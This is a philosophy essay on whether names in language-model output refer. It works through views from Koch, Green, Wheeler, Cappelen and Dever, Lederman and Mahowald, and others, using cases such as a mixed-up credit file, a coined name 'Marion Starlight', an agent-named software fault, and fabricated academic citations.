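Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but calls his argument for it "needlessly controversial". Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, in which someone utters words with sensitivity to their grammar. A person might say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs, even if the speaker doesn't know this. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings. Green's argument also covers words like "and" and "must", which Koch's theory of names leaves out.

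Green particularly objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the training texts do, because models learn from statistics and people apparently don't. A text may also record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a model without vision can't do. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how models do it. A person who can't see the ball, or who can't apologise or give warnings, can still use names to refer. Many current models can process images, so the beach ball is no longer a good example, but Koch's argument doesn't depend on perception.

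Koch also thinks Green makes reference too easy. Suppose Koch makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and somebody he has never heard of happens to have that name. He has used it correctly as a noun, but he hasn't referred to that person. Green could answer that a noise someone has just invented isn't a word of the language, so it has no usual meaning to keep. But then he would have to explain why a model's "Peano" is the established name and not a new invention spelled the same way. The obvious explanation is that the model got it from people who were using the established name, which brings back the causal chain Green hoped to do without.

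It is also unclear whether phatic acts are possible without intentions. Koch points out that someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said the word "go". If this is because the person didn't intend to say a word, Green faces the same problem as Kripke.

Green's account of shared names is more helpful. Training text mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, so the name is ambiguous in a model's output, as it is in ours. If the sentence also mentions the doctrine of the four causes, it is probably about the philosopher. Sometimes nothing settles which Aristotle is meant, but this happens with human speakers too.

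### States inside the model

The arguments so far concern the words a model produces. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether the internal states that produce those words can also be about things in the world. It starts from an older puzzle by Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word leads only to more words. Similarly, a language model computes with lists of numbers, called vectors, which seem to lead only to more vectors.

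Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that explain what a representation is about by what it is for. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises their two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected, in a model's case by training, because it carries that information. Suppose raters reward a model for factual answers, and this strengthens an internal state because it helps the model get the facts about Peano right. Whether those answers are factual depends on what Peano did, not just on which words usually occur together. The state would then have what Coelho Mollo and Millière call a world-involving function. They think pre-training on text can also produce such functions by itself, though only in limited domains. In their view, adding cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

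One objection is that the raters probably check the answers against an encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia is wrong about Peano, training will favour states that match the encyclopedia rather than the man. That may not be a serious problem, since people also learn about Peano from what others wrote, and an error in an encyclopedia is still an error about him. But it shows that a model's internal states may depend on the history of a name as much as the model's words do.

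Rhee accepts much of this but thinks philosophers rely too much on the image of a word or state hooked onto a single object. He proposes that reference consists in a *referential profile*, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, and ways of using and correcting a word. We judge that someone is talking about Paris, France, because she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, and accept corrections. A model can acquire the parts of a profile that leave traces in language, and it stores them across its weights. It lacks others, such as a memory of walking by the Seine. Rhee calls its reference "derivative". Since a thinker can have more or less of a profile, his view suggests that reference comes in degrees.

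Luke is a difficult case for this view. He has almost no profile for Peano, yet he refers to Peano and not to Gödel. A profile may be better evidence of how well someone can talk about Peano than of whether they are talking about him. Profiles also resemble functional roles and have the same drawback as a basis for shared content, since hardly any two speakers will have the same one.

### A word that refers and a thought about Peano

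Even if the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, it doesn't follow that the model has a de re thought about him. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a name that refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier has Peano in mind.

A speaker can also refer to something other than what the speaker's words refer to. In Green's example, a neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. She has the wolfhound in mind, although "deerhound" is the word for another breed. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, argue only about words and set aside whether the model itself refers. Koch is sympathetic to the idea that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to, but doesn't argue for it. He assumes that models have no thoughts, so he hasn't shown that they think about Peano. Green's phatic acts require no understanding, and Baggio and Murphy's proposal concerns only what the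 text is about.

The vector grounding argument goes further, because it concerns the states a model computes with. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't trying to show that models understand anything or have mental properties. To have a de re thought about Peano, a model would also have to use such a state in reasoning, and the state would have to remain about him when the model's information about him changed.

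One could test this by taking a model that has learned about Peano only from Luke's article and giving it a text that says Gödel, not Peano, proved incompleteness. If "Peano" were just the model's label for whoever proved incompleteness, it should conclude that Peano is Gödel, or find the new text contradictory. If it instead stops crediting Peano with the proof but still treats him as a separate person, about whom it now knows almost nothing, it is doing what Luke would do, and that would be evidence of a de re thought. The history of the name would then help to explain why the thought is about Peano, much as Pollock explained how a listener comes to think about a speaker's car.

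Suppose a developer called Priya knows of Peano only from a lecture on his axioms for arithmetic, while her model has processed thousands of pages that mention him. If Koch is right, her uses of "Peano" and the model's trace back to the same man. When the model writes that Peano died in 1932, Priya can check this against biographical records, and it is true if the same statement from her would be. Pollock would call their uses of the name convergent. Two copies of the model are in the same position even if they have never exchanged a message, because, unlike the Greeks and the Atlanteans, they have a common source for the name.

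All of this could be true even if the model had no thoughts. If it does have thoughts about Peano, it and Priya think of the same man, but none of these arguments shows that they think of him in the same way. So Pollock could accept everything Koch says about names and still deny that Priya and the model share a de re content.

A shared name also doesn't guarantee that the model will refer to the person Priya means. Suppose a new colleague called Peano joins her team, and she asks the model when Peano's birthday is. It answers that he was born on 27 August 1858. This is true of the mathematician, whose name the model inherited in the way Koch describes, but Priya was asking about her colleague.

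## A bank's computer and its customers: reference fixed by designers

If Priya's colleague Peano opens a bank account, the bank's computer will send him letters with his name at the top. The name refers to him and not to the mathematician, although the computer's only information about him is his record. It refers to him because people at the bank set up the computer to copy names from customers' records. Designers' intentions might also explain how the names in a chatbot's answers refer.

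### Two Samuels

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler (2025) defends this view in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and that both get messages from Bank of America addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about only one of them, though no bank employee had either man in mind. When Wheeler filled in a form at the bank, he meant himself by "Samuel", and the computer took the name from that form.

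Wheeler explains this by intentions that no single person needs to have in mind at the time. The bank and its customers share a project, part of which is that each "Samuel" should stand for a particular customer. Wheeler calls such shared intentions "collective intentionality", a term he takes from John Searle. The intention is general and doesn't refer to any Samuel. The form that each man filled in determines which of them a message is about.

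Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that "you" in a bank's form letter refers to whoever receives the letter, though the designers never met any of the bank's customers. This doesn't depend on computers, since the "you" on a billboard reading "Jesus loves you" refers to passing motorists, who are also strangers.

### From the bank to the chatbot

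Wheeler rejects Koch's claim that a chatbot inherits names through its training text. He thinks training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this with counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where what Kant meant makes no difference to the count. So, on his view, a chatbot that writes "Peano" is not another link in the chain that leads back to Peano.

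The comparison understates what training picks up. How often people write "1858" after "Peano was born in" depends on when Peano was born, whereas how often a book uses "and" has little to do with its subject. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works. He accepts that it can't observe its own workings, but trusts its account because it repeats public documentation. But that documentation only describes the training process. It doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the process preserves the reference of names.

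Wheeler still thinks that a chatbot's sentences are true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers to people's questions. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display is a true statement of the temperature when it works as its designers intended. Wheeler borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do, whether a designer or evolution gave it that job. An exact duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident would have no proper function and no history of training on human writing. Wheeler holds that its sentences wouldn't be true, however sensible they looked.

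A thermostat's designers connected it to a sensor in a particular room, and the bank's designers connected "Samuel" to a particular record, but a chatbot's designers wanted it to give true answers about everything. That intention is the same whether an answer mentions Peano or Gödel, so something else must determine which man each name stands for. Stone and Stojnić object that programmers decided what "you" would do in the bank's letters, but when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to a writer who wanted advice about her essays, no designer had decided that the phrase should refer to them. They conclude that designers' intentions can't give a chatbot's text its content. In their view, all words, including people's, get their meanings from their conventional forms, their causal histories and the way they fit into a conversation.

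Wheeler suggests that a chatbot treats a name as something like a very detailed description. If someone asks it about "Tom Jones", it uses the rest of the conversation to choose between the singer, the lyricist and the character in Fielding's novel. But if a description determines the referent, Kripke's objection applies, and a model with enough false information about Peano would refer to somebody else. Wheeler could say instead that the designers meant the model to use "Peano" as other people do. Then other people's use would connect the name to Peano, and the design would explain only why the model's use follows theirs. This is very close to Koch's view, which also relies on the model's design to keep names attached to their referents.

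### Lucie's credit score

In Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Lucie applies for a mortgage online and gives the bank access to her social media accounts. A neural network called SmartCredit assigns her a very poor score of 550, and the bank turns her down without any employee looking at her application. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output mean that someone is a high risk, and what makes it about Lucie.

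With an ordinary program, we can answer such questions by reading the code. Suppose a program prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008. A number with no such divisor is prime by definition, so we can see from the program's steps why its output is about primes. SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections between its artificial neurons, and we couldn't tell from inspecting them that they have anything to do with mortgages. Cappelen and Dever compare this to searching the threads of a dollar bill for what makes it valuable. They think the answer lies in the network's relations to people and things outside it, as Kripke held for names.

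Kripke's account describes people, however, and SmartCredit neither names anything nor intends to keep a name's reference. Cappelen and Dever propose removing the parts of the account that are specific to humans and applying the rest. For "high risk", they replace the naming ceremony with training. Developers gave the network millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and training adjusted the network's connections to bring its scores closer to the assessors'. This anchored the network's output to the property the assessors were judging.

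On this account, small decisions by developers help to fix what an output means. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels the old cases and marks three reliable borrowers as high risk by mistake. The output still means "high risk" if Pat's intention settles its meaning, but it may mean "high risk, or one of those three people" if the meaning depends on what the cases labelled high risk actually have in common.

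Cappelen and Dever think that the way developers measure errors could also change which property the output stands for. Suppose the network gives a probability of only 0.01 that a certain customer is high risk, and she is. Lowering that probability to 0.001 would raise the penalty from 1.960 to 1.996 under one common measure, the Brier score, but from 2 to 3 under another, log loss. Training with log loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly.

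Cappelen and Dever choose between such possibilities by asking which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge. They adapted this test from Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and forms three false beliefs about her character, which happen to be true of Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand. If we took his "she" to refer to Ceres, more of his beliefs would be true, but he can't know anything about Ceres by looking at Bea. He does know that Bea is in front of him, so we should take him to be referring to Bea. Williamson's test concerns the speaker's knowledge, but Cappelen and Dever changed it to concern the interpreter's knowledge, because we use such machines to find things out for ourselves.

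### Most of Lucie's file comes from Denise

SmartCredit hardly uses the name "Lucie" in its calculations. The network works on a large collection of facts from her application, bank records and social media accounts. Its output might therefore mean only that whoever fits all these facts is high risk. The bank would then be assuming that Lucie fits them, though nobody could check such a long list and some of it is bound to be wrong.

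To avoid this result, Cappelen and Dever treat the collection as a mental file and apply Gareth Evans's theory that a file is about the dominant source of its information, even if the information is false. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first, most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and eventually the name refers to him. Pollock's case of the man who came home to his lover's twin is similar, but Evans explains more fully why the referent changes.

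In Cappelen and Dever's version for machines, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. This doesn't cover Lucie, whose details reach SmartCredit only when she applies, so we need to extend it to later input. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that not everything with a cause represents its cause. This is a good reason to think a dominant source isn't enough by itself, but the source could still determine whom a file is about if something else makes the file a representation.

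Suppose a clerk mixes up Lucie's record with that of Denise, who used to live at the same address. Lucie has never missed a payment, but eighty of the hundred entries in her file come from Denise's record, which shows years of missed payments. SmartCredit outputs "high risk", and the bank writes to Lucie refusing her the mortgage.

If the designers' intention determines whom the output is about, the output is about Lucie, because the designers meant each score to be about the person who had applied. The output is then false, and Denise's eighty entries are misinformation about Lucie.

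If the dominant source determines the referent, the output seems to be about Denise, in which case it is true. But Evans didn't simply count entries, because some information matters more than the rest. Lucie's twenty entries include her name and the amount she wants to borrow, which matter most to the people handling her application. Denise's missed payments probably affected the score most. Cappelen and Dever think that dominance depends partly on what interpreters care about, so a file's referent could change without any change in the file. The test of which interpretation gives us more knowledge doesn't clearly favour either woman. We could learn something about Denise by taking the output to be about her, but only if we had already discovered the mix-up.

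We can also ask what the system is for. Cappelen and Dever use SmartCredit's function to explain how it could attribute high risk to Lucie, rather than merely represent her and represent high risk. They suggest three possible sources of that function: the designers' purposes, whatever counts as survival for the system itself, or the goals of the people and the machine taken together. On each account, SmartCredit's function is plausibly to help the bank decide about applicants, so the output is about Lucie.

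The network on its own may have a more limited function, which is to score whatever record it receives, much as the program Toast cooks whichever egg is in front of it. In training it learned to match assessors' scores, regardless of whose records they were scoring. If so, its output would be about Lucie only because the rest of the bank's system attaches it to her application.

A system's function can also differ from what its designers intended. Suppose the designers built SmartCredit to assess individuals, but for years the bank has used its scores to set limits for whole households and has retrained it on whether households repaid. Its function may now be to assess Lucie's household, though its designers never intended this.

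In the mix-up, the output seems to be about Lucie. She can reasonably complain that the bank has said something false about her. If the output were about Denise, the bank's only mistake would have been to send a true statement to the wrong person. The dominant source is more useful for working out whom the score is evidence about. Anyone who discovers the mix-up should stop relying on the score for Lucie and may want to check Denise's loans.

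Designers' intentions can also conflict. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and a nurse who gives the medication to Jane has done what he said. Similarly, the bank's designers may have intended each score to be about the person who applied and also about the person with the customer number on the file. If the bank gave Lucie's number to somebody else by mistake, these would be different people, and the designers may never have considered which intention should take priority.

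### Contents we may not have

Developers can also change what an output means without noticing. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, and later retrains it to reduce the money lost on bad loans. The network now makes more apparent mistakes about who will default, but many of these may not be mistakes, because its answer "no" may now mean "not safe from a *costly* default". If so, an employee who still reads it the old way will misunderstand it, though a colleague could easily explain the new meaning.

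Other meanings might be impossible to explain in our language. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI system that searches a huge amount of data to find out why people in a certain community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We may have no word or existing category for what these have in common. An AI system that prints the English words "Lucie is high risk" may not mean by them what we would.

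The facts that determine a system's contents may also be alien to us. Cappelen and Dever discuss GPT-3, an early language model that learned from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The way the archive selects and stores text might help to determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They offer this only as a possibility, and they recognize that someone could make a similar proposal about a pet rock, claiming that it is saying that it's snowing because that is what the position of its quartz crystals means. They reply that a proposal must explain how contents could serve the purposes we expect them to serve, such as helping us to judge whether a system's actions make sense. By analogy, a society without money would not be in a recession merely because everyone needed a haircut, but it could be in one if bartering slowed down.

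Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever have since argued that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, with beliefs and desires, and complain that this leaves unclear what a chatbot's intention to communicate would be. The possibility of alien contents doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with such contents. The first is to match an alien content with one of our own that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it. On some theories these have different contents, but a listener who mistook one for the other would usually understand the speaker well enough. The second is to adopt the alien content ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes the system's red light flash, but this alone would tell us very little about the feature. It would be better if "gloobish"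 came to mean the feature itself, in the way that a person's word "beech" means beeches because he defers to people who can recognise them. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way.

These examples mostly concern properties. Matching contents may be easier when they concern a particular person, such as Lucie. Cappelen and Dever suggest that, in the limiting case, a shared referent might make two contents similar enough for communication. We might then learn something about Lucie from a network that sorts customers in ways we can't describe, if we could establish that it was referring to her.

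### What Marta shares with SmartCredit

When SmartCredit assesses Lucie, its developers have probably never heard of her. They may believe that every score is about the person who applied, but that belief is de dicto and is no more about Lucie than about any other customer. So they can determine whom an output refers to without having a de re thought about that person.

Suppose that Lucie complains and a developer called Marta investigates, with Lucie in mind. If the designers' intention or the system's function determines whom the score is about, Marta and SmartCredit share a referent, despite the mix-up. If the dominant source determines it, they may not, because the score may be about Denise. Marta couldn't find out whom the score is about by examining the network alone. She would also have to find out where the entries came from and how the bank uses the scores. *Propositional Interpretability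 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that, if externalism is right, interpreting an AI system requires knowledge of its environment as well as its computations.

Cappelen and Dever imagine that developers in Oslo train a network to recognise ducks and email a copy to Austin. They ask whether the copy's outputs are also about ducks. It seems natural to say that they are, since the copy's weights come from the same training. Similarly, if the bank sent a copy of SmartCredit to another bank, "high risk" could keep its meaning. But the copy's scores would be about the other bank's customers, because they would come from that bank's records.

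Even when Marta and SmartCredit share a referent, they needn't share a content. Suppose the clerk corrects Lucie's file, but the bank has another file on her under her maiden name. SmartCredit gives one file a score of 550 and the other 800. Both scores are about Lucie, and the network has made no calculation error, just as Ralph made no logical error about Ortcutt. If the scores express thoughts about her, those thoughts differ in content, because a rational thinker could accept one and doubt the other. Marta knows that both files are Lucie's and thinks of her in only one way, which can't be the same as both of SmartCredit's ways.

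If there were only one file, this argument for a difference would disappear, but Marta's thinking about Lucie would still be quite different from SmartCredit's scoring of her. If Marta heard that Lucie had got a better job, she would expect Lucie to be a safer borrower, but SmartCredit's score wouldn't change until somebody updated the file. The bank has less reason to care about this difference than about whether Marta can tell whose information the network is using. If each entry had carried the number of the customer it came from, she could have seen that eighty of them were Denise's.

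## A name the model made up: new things and things that do not exist

Peano had his name long before any language model used it, and Lucie gave the bank her name. But a model can also make up a name. If it coins one for something that nobody has named before, such as a fault in a program, the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. A made-up name may also refer to nothing, as when a model cites an article that nobody wrote.

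### Meaning at second hand

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from an idea they credit to Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call their version of this view bibliotechnism. If it is right, a model's words can have only derived meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet, and the name on a photocopy of her page refers to him too, because the machine copied what she wrote. This would be true even if nobody supervised the copying, for example if the page blew into a faulty copier that started by itself.

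Unlike a photocopier, though, language models produce new sentences all the time. Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs to explain how a new sentence could have a derived meaning.

Suppose a program picks single words at random from its training text and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet. Its output is nearly always gibberish, but very rarely it might read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald hold that this sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because nothing in the process connected its words.

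A slightly better program chooses each word based on the one before it. If it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it chose "wrote" because that word often follows "Shakespeare", and "plays" because that word often follows "wrote". The word "Shakespeare" affected the choice of "plays" only through "wrote", and Lederman and Mahowald think this connection is probably too weak for the whole sentence to mean anything.

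A program could take a sentence somebody has written and replace each name in it with another name from the training text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has thought it before, but it is meaningful because the name came from people who used it for Plato and the program reliably keeps the original writer's sentence structure.

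A language model also writes one token at a time, but its choice of each token depends on all the text so far, so the parts of a sentence can fit together. Grammar alone wouldn't make the result meaningful, since some grammatical sentences are impossible to understand. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model must also be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, in the sense that someone could understand it by the ordinary conventions of the language. As a rough test, they ask whether different training would have changed the output. A model that writes intelligible English after training on it would have written gibberish if trained on gibberish. This partly answers Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that a photocopy is meaningful but deny that models preserve meaning as a copier does.

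### Marion Starlight

The account so far works only for words that people have already used. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under that name without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training text called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the model can't have copied the reference along with the name.

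The name may not have referred to Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the model had merely strung together facts that suited several of these men, there would be no fact about which of them Marion Starlight was. For the name to refer to Robespierre, something must have tied the model's choice of facts to him in particular. Asking for more facts wouldn't show this, because the model might settle on one man only in order to answer. A better test is to restart the conversation from the same point many times and see whether the later facts always fit the same man.

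Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this doubt. In it, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts, and then describes the picture using those names. Nobody can have referred to these parts in the training text under any name, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

### The fault called Double Heron

A more practical example is a bookshop that runs two agents. One of them finds in the payment logs that forty customers have each paid twice for an order. It traces this to a fault in the checkout program, finds no earlier report of the fault, and names it Double Heron. It then leaves a note telling the other agent, which repairs the shop's programs, that Double Heron makes customers pay twice when they use a gift voucher.

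Olga, who manages the website, told the agents to name any new fault they found, and she meant each name to stand for the fault being named. But she is asleep and has never heard of this fault, so her intention is as general as the one behind the bank's letters to "SAMUEL". Even if her intention helps supply the reference, something else must connect the name to one fault rather than another.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that such intentions are necessary. They imagine a process that feeds a model random prompts, one of which happens to be the request that produced Marion Starlight. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They make a similar point about designers. Suppose one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. They think it would be odd if only the first team's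 model could produce names that refer.

These cases may show that a coined name can refer without anyone's intention behind it, but they don't show that Olga's intention plays no role. Suppose an ordinary program numbers customers' complaints as they come in. Nobody thinks the program has beliefs, yet "4471" stands for a particular complaint because people set up the program to number complaints that way. So we can't infer that an agent has intentions just because it coins a name that refers.

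Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists would do better to appeal to readers, as Cappelen and Dever do when they ask which interpretation would give us the most knowledge. But they object that a listener could also learn about the weather from a frog that had evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain", even though the frog hasn't produced a word. Letting the reader's own understanding determine what a name stands for raises a further difficulty. Suppose the second agent finds some other flaw in the checkout program and takes that to be Double Heron. We want to say that it has misunderstood the note, but we couldn't if its understanding determined what the name stood for.

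Another possibility is that the first agent does have intentions. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald take a good explanation to be one that makes fairly accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances without too much work. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to doesn't help us predict when it will fall. But if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she'll buy some, and that she won't want more after her third cup. We can predict the mistakes of ELIZA, an early chatbot, much better by treating it as a table of stock replies than by supposing that it had beliefs, though it may have convinced some people that it did.

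This thin notion of belief doesn't require consciousness, intelligence, or an identifiable part of the system that is the belief, and it suits the first agent quite well. If we suppose the agent believes there is a fault, wants it fixed, and intends "Double Heron" as its name, we can predict that it will search the logs for more double payments, add them to its note, and close the matter once they stop. We could in principle predict the same things from its weights and the prompt, but no one could do the calculation by hand. The second agent could also meet Kripke's condition for borrowing a name, if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it intends the name to refer to what it refers to in the note.

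Lederman and Mahowald claim that interpretationism would solve their problem easily, but they don't claim that it is true. They accept that models often behave inconsistently, in ways that are hard to explain by attributing beliefs to them, and that the naming tasks are also evidence for representations of a more general kind, which may not be beliefs. Someone who rejects interpretationism could therefore agree that the agent keeps track of the fault and still deny that it intends anything.

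Finally, a description might fix what the name refers to without anyone's help. The words in the note have derived meaning, and presumably so does the practice of introducing a name by describing what it names, since the training text contains many examples. "Double Heron" would then refer to whatever fault makes customers pay twice when they use a voucher.

But suppose the agent was wrong about the vouchers, and the fault actually occurs when a customer reloads a slow page, the voucher page being the slowest. If the name stood for whatever fitted the description, it would stand for nothing, or for some other fault that did involve vouchers. That seems wrong, because the agent was investigating whatever had caused the forty double payments. "The fault that caused these payments" is a much better description, but it picks out the right fault only because the agent had the log entries for them.

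I think this is the most convincing answer for faults and other things that leave traces. The log entries determine which fault the name is for, and Olga's instructions or the agent's own intentions make it a name. The second agent then comes to think of the fault much as Pollock's listener came to think of the white car. If it reports that Double Heron has nothing to do with vouchers, it has corrected the first agent's description and kept the name for the same fault. The second agent can do this more easily if the note includes the forty log entries as well as the theory about vouchers.

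### Dilapedes

Now suppose there were no double payments. A test program wrote each line of the log twice, so both agents are looking for a fault that doesn't exist. By coincidence, the checkout program does contain a fault that would make voucher customers pay twice, but it has never been triggered. Because this fault fits the note exactly, we might be tempted to say that the note was about it all along.

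Pollock has a case that suggests otherwise. Richard tells him about a pre-Socratic philosopher called Dilapedes, who held that everything is broken. Richard is making this up, but there was a real philosopher with that name and view, whom Richard has never heard of. The representation Pollock forms from the story stands for nobody, because Richard was talking about nobody. The real Dilapedes matches every detail Richard gave, but the story wasn't based on him.

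Similarly, the second agent might find the real voucher fault, fix it, and report that it has dealt with Double Heron. Olga's checkout program would be better, but only by luck.

As with the President of Aegelia, a listener who mistook the real Dilapedes for Richard's, and read about him for long enough, would end up thinking about the real man. Pollock adds that if the listener discovered the mistake, he should give up whatever he had learned only from Richard, even if it happened to be true. A name that began as an invention can become the name of something real, but only through some contact with the real thing or with people who know about it.

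### Hob, Nob and the witch

If Richard tells the same story to two people, they seem to be thinking of the same philosopher, although there is nobody they are both thinking of. Peter Geach called this intentional identity. In his 1967 example, Hob thinks that a witch has harmed Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether the same witch killed Cob's sow. In the version in *Intentional Identity and Coordination* (Chen 2017), Hob and Nob live at opposite ends of a town and have never heard of each other. There are no witches, but both men have read in the local newspaper that one is terrorising the town, and each blames her for a friend's trouble.

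It seems true that Hob and Nob suspect the same witch, but it is surprisingly hard to spell this out:

- There is a witch whom both men suspect. This is false, because there are no witches.
- Hob thinks that a witch harmed Bob's mare, and Nob thinks that the witch who harmed Bob's mare killed the sow. But Nob may know nothing about Bob's mare.
- Hob thinks that a witch harmed the mare, and Nob thinks that the witch Hob suspects killed the sow. But Nob has never heard of Hob.

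Using the same description wouldn't guarantee that Hob and Nob are thinking of the same witch either. Suppose Hob thinks that the tallest witch in the world raised a storm, and Nob thinks that the tallest witch in the world has gold teeth. If Hob has his neighbour Freya in mind and Nob has his neighbour Ingrid in mind, they are thinking of different people. Chen concludes that Hob and Nob are coordinated because they both got their witch from the same newspaper story. If they had read independent stories in two newspapers, they would not have been thinking of the same witch, however similar the stories were.

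Friend, in *Judgements of Co-Identification*, agrees that the links between people matter most, but denies that there is always a right answer. On Friend's account, people who talk about something that doesn't exist belong to a network of communication like the one that leads back to Peano, but theirs leads back to no object. Producers put information into the network and consumers take it out. For example, the astronomer Le Verrier started a network when he predicted a planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune. He then started another in much the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. There was no such planet, but the name caught on, and everyone who took it up could discuss Vulcan with everyone else.

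When an object exists, whether two people refer to it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Friend holds that when there is no object, we can only judge whether it is better or worse to treat two people's thoughts as about the same thing, and that this judgement may depend on our purpose. Most British people treat Father Christmas and Santa Claus as one person, while a historian of folklore has good reason to separate them because they have different origins, and both are right. Some judgements are still better than others, because the networks through which people pass on names and ideas are real, and we can find out who got an idea from whom.

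Friend also discusses a case by Walter Edelberg that has no such link. An American and a Soviet team, each unaware of the other, try to explain the same anomaly in deep space by positing a dense region of galaxies. They give the region different names and slightly different positions, but no such region exists. Most of us would probably say they had the same thing in mind. Friend accepts this as a reasonable decision but doesn't think the facts require it. If the teams had put their regions far apart, we would probably decide differently.

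### An article nobody wrote

Fabricated references are the most common case in which a model invents a name for nothing and other people start using it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake, with the rate rising twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. The problem is older than language models. According to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), somebody made up an article to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's reference format, without trying to refer to any article, and authors went on to cite it nearly 400 times.

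In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article by him, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. He searched for the title and found it again with a different journal, the date 2022, and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. He had worked with Piattoeva, but they hadn't written this article either (Williamson 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*).

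Google Scholar also had an entry for the article, which by then had 43 citations. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how this can happen. Google Scholar extracts the references from the papers it collects and tries to match each one to a document. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, with no link to a text. This is useful for real works that exist only in print. But a fabricated article can get an entry in the same way, and the entry then collects citations as careless authors find it, assume the article exists, and cite it.

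Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It replied confidently that the article existed and gave as its source a web page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes discovered the fabrication by finding a social media post by the supposed authors, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

Nobody has established where the citation started. Tay found papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that cite it, and suspects that people may have made the first mistakes. But these papers came from poor sources whose dates may be wrong, and a paper from 2019 could hardly have cited either version Williamson describes. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later study of the same citation. The study argues that models produce such references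 predictably, by recombining real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

If that study is right, models may have invented the article more than once. Some of the 43 citations would then belong to a chain of copying, and others would be like the work of the second team of astronomers. Chen's test gives a clear answer for citations that authors copied from the same entry, since the entry is their common cause, as the newspaper was for Hob and Nob. The answer is less clear for two models that produced the same title independently, because their training text may be a common cause of both citations but, unlike the newspaper, needn't have mentioned any such article.

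Friend's approach seems more helpful here. Someone tracing how the error spread should treat the 2021 and 2022 versions as one article, because they probably have connected histories. A librarian checking a reference list has to treat them as two, because one would be in the *European Educational Research Journal* and the other in *Education and Information Technologies*, and each needs a separate search.

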